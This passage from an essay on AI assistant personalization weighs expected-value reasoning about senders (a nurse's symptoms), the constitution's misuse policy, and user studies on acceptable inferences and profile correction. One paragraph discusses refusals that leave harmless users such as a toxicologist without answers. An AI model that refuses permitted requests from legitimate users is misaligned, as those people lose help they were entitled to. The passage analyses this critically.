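The best reply is "ring 111", because so much depends on it for the 20 senders who are seriously ill. An assistant that pictured only the typical sender would tell everyone to rest. If only one sender in 1,000 were seriously ill, "rest" would score higher, by 4.6 to 2.1. The two replies score equally when about one sender in 150 is seriously ill.

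The constitution applies this reasoning mainly to misuse. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would use the answer to hurt people, because the harm would be so great. It can help with other requests even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer could do little damage.

One objection is that this gives the typical sender a worse reply. In the example, 98% of senders get a reply worth 2 to them when they could have had one worth 5. If an assistant reasons this way about every message, most users will almost always get a warning they don't need.

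The objection is weak in the nurse's case. She doesn't know whether she is one of the 980 or one of the 20, so the policy with the best average outcome is also the best choice for her. The objection is stronger when senders know which group they are in. A toxicologist who asks how a poison works knows that she is harmless, and a refusal protects other people while leaving her without an answer. The formula adds up gains and losses but ignores who bears them, so it would allow the same innocent people to lose out every time. Someone who accepts the method can reply that the toxicologist should give evidence of her job, but this puts the burden on her, and people who find it hard to prove who they are will get less help.

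The formula also brings back the reference class problem, because the model has to choose which senders to count. A rate of 20 in 1,000 might be right for everyone who types those words but too low for people of the nurse's age who say they don't fuss. The constitution's phrase about context doesn't settle how narrow the class should be. The model also has no records of what happened to earlier senders, so it has to guess both the weights and the values.

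### Which inferences users accept

Companies' rules don't show what users find acceptable. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that reads someone's ChatGPT history and lists what a model could infer from it. From a request to polish a sick note to a manager, a model might infer that the user feels pressure to work while ill. The tool gave each inference a confidence rating and links to the messages behind it, much as Grundy kept the reasons for its guesses. Eighteen regular users judged 215 inferences about themselves.

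Participants reacted with more curiosity than alarm, though most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Some of these inferences were wrong or misleading. Others were accurate, but participants wanted them hidden or didn't think the system needed them. The two complaints call for different controls, because people wanted to correct or delete the wrong inferences, while some accepted accurate ones as long as they could limit who used them.

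Participants were generally comfortable with the chatbot's provider making and using inferences, even if they described themselves as very concerned about privacy. They were much less comfortable with advertisers or other companies' apps doing so. The nurse might be glad if an assistant advising her about her legs worked out that she is old and lives alone, but she might object if a company selling stairlifts learned the same thing.

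Eighteen regular ChatGPT users can't represent the public, and people who most dislike being profiled may not use it at all. The inferences came from the researchers' tool, so they show what a model could conclude about users, not what ChatGPT had concluded. Participants in the earlier dashboard study, who saw a model's own readings of them, had similarly mixed feelings.

### Asking, showing or answering everyone alike

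An assistant that is unsure about a user can ask. In the invented example, suppose it first asks about chest pain, breathlessness and fainting. Of the 20 seriously ill people, 16 report at least one of these symptoms, as do 98 of the other 980. The assistant tells these 114 people to ring 111. Only 4 of the remaining 886 are seriously ill, which is fewer than one in 150, so by the formula it should tell all 886 to rest, including the four who need help. Asking raises the average value from 3.2 to 4.0, so it is worthwhile if the time and trouble to each sender amount to less than 0.8.

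A question can also be useless because the answer wouldn't change the advice. If only 10 of the 20 seriously ill people reported the symptom, as could happen with heart attacks in older people, 10 of the remaining 892 would be seriously ill, or about one in 89. The assistant should then tell everyone to ring 111, whatever they answer.

Showing users what the assistant has inferred about them suits guesses that carry over between chats, because one correction can improve many answers. Many of these guesses need correcting. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had a model list lasting facts about real users from their chats, and human readers judged the results. The most common fault among the doubtful items was overgeneralization, such as deciding that someone "is learning French" because of one request for a translation. The model also mistook details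 in a fictional cover letter for facts about the user. In a small trial, a second model flagged doubtful items for revision, and the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. An assistant could run such a check before showing users its profile of them, which would leave them less to correct.

Jain and colleagues suggest that a chat window could also mark which stored details influenced each reply. Users would then know when their profile had been used, but only if the marks were accurate, and models' own accounts of what influenced them often aren't. A company also can't always let users overrule its inferences. It can safely believe the nurse when she says she wants clinical terms, because only she is affected if she is wrong, but it can't do the same with age, because some users would gain by giving a false one.

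The third option is to answer everyone the same way. Findings by Zhang and colleagues give this some support. When models used facts about a person to tailor a reply, people judged the result no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases. Models also treated 20 to 40% more facts as relevant than people did. However, the judges often disagreed with one another, and they were not the users whose chats supplied the facts, so the 54.6% figure may miss benefits that only those users would notice.

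When an assistant gives everyone the same answer, that answer in practice suits the default user. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, warn that tailoring can put people in categories without their consent. But they point out that minority groups may need more adjustment from the defaults, and so have to do the work of adapting the system. If an assistant never tailors its answers, these users can't get a suitable one even by doing that work.

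The three remedies suit different parts of an answer. Facts should be the same for everyone, and so should a recommended salary. An assistant can ask about anything that would change how urgent the problem is, such as the nurse's age and whether she has started a new medicine. If it keeps a note that she prefers clinical language, it can show her the note. It can also give every reader the same reply, which lists the signs that mean ringing 999 at once and tells everyone else to ring 111 tonight. The nurse can check herself against that list without telling the assistant anything more.
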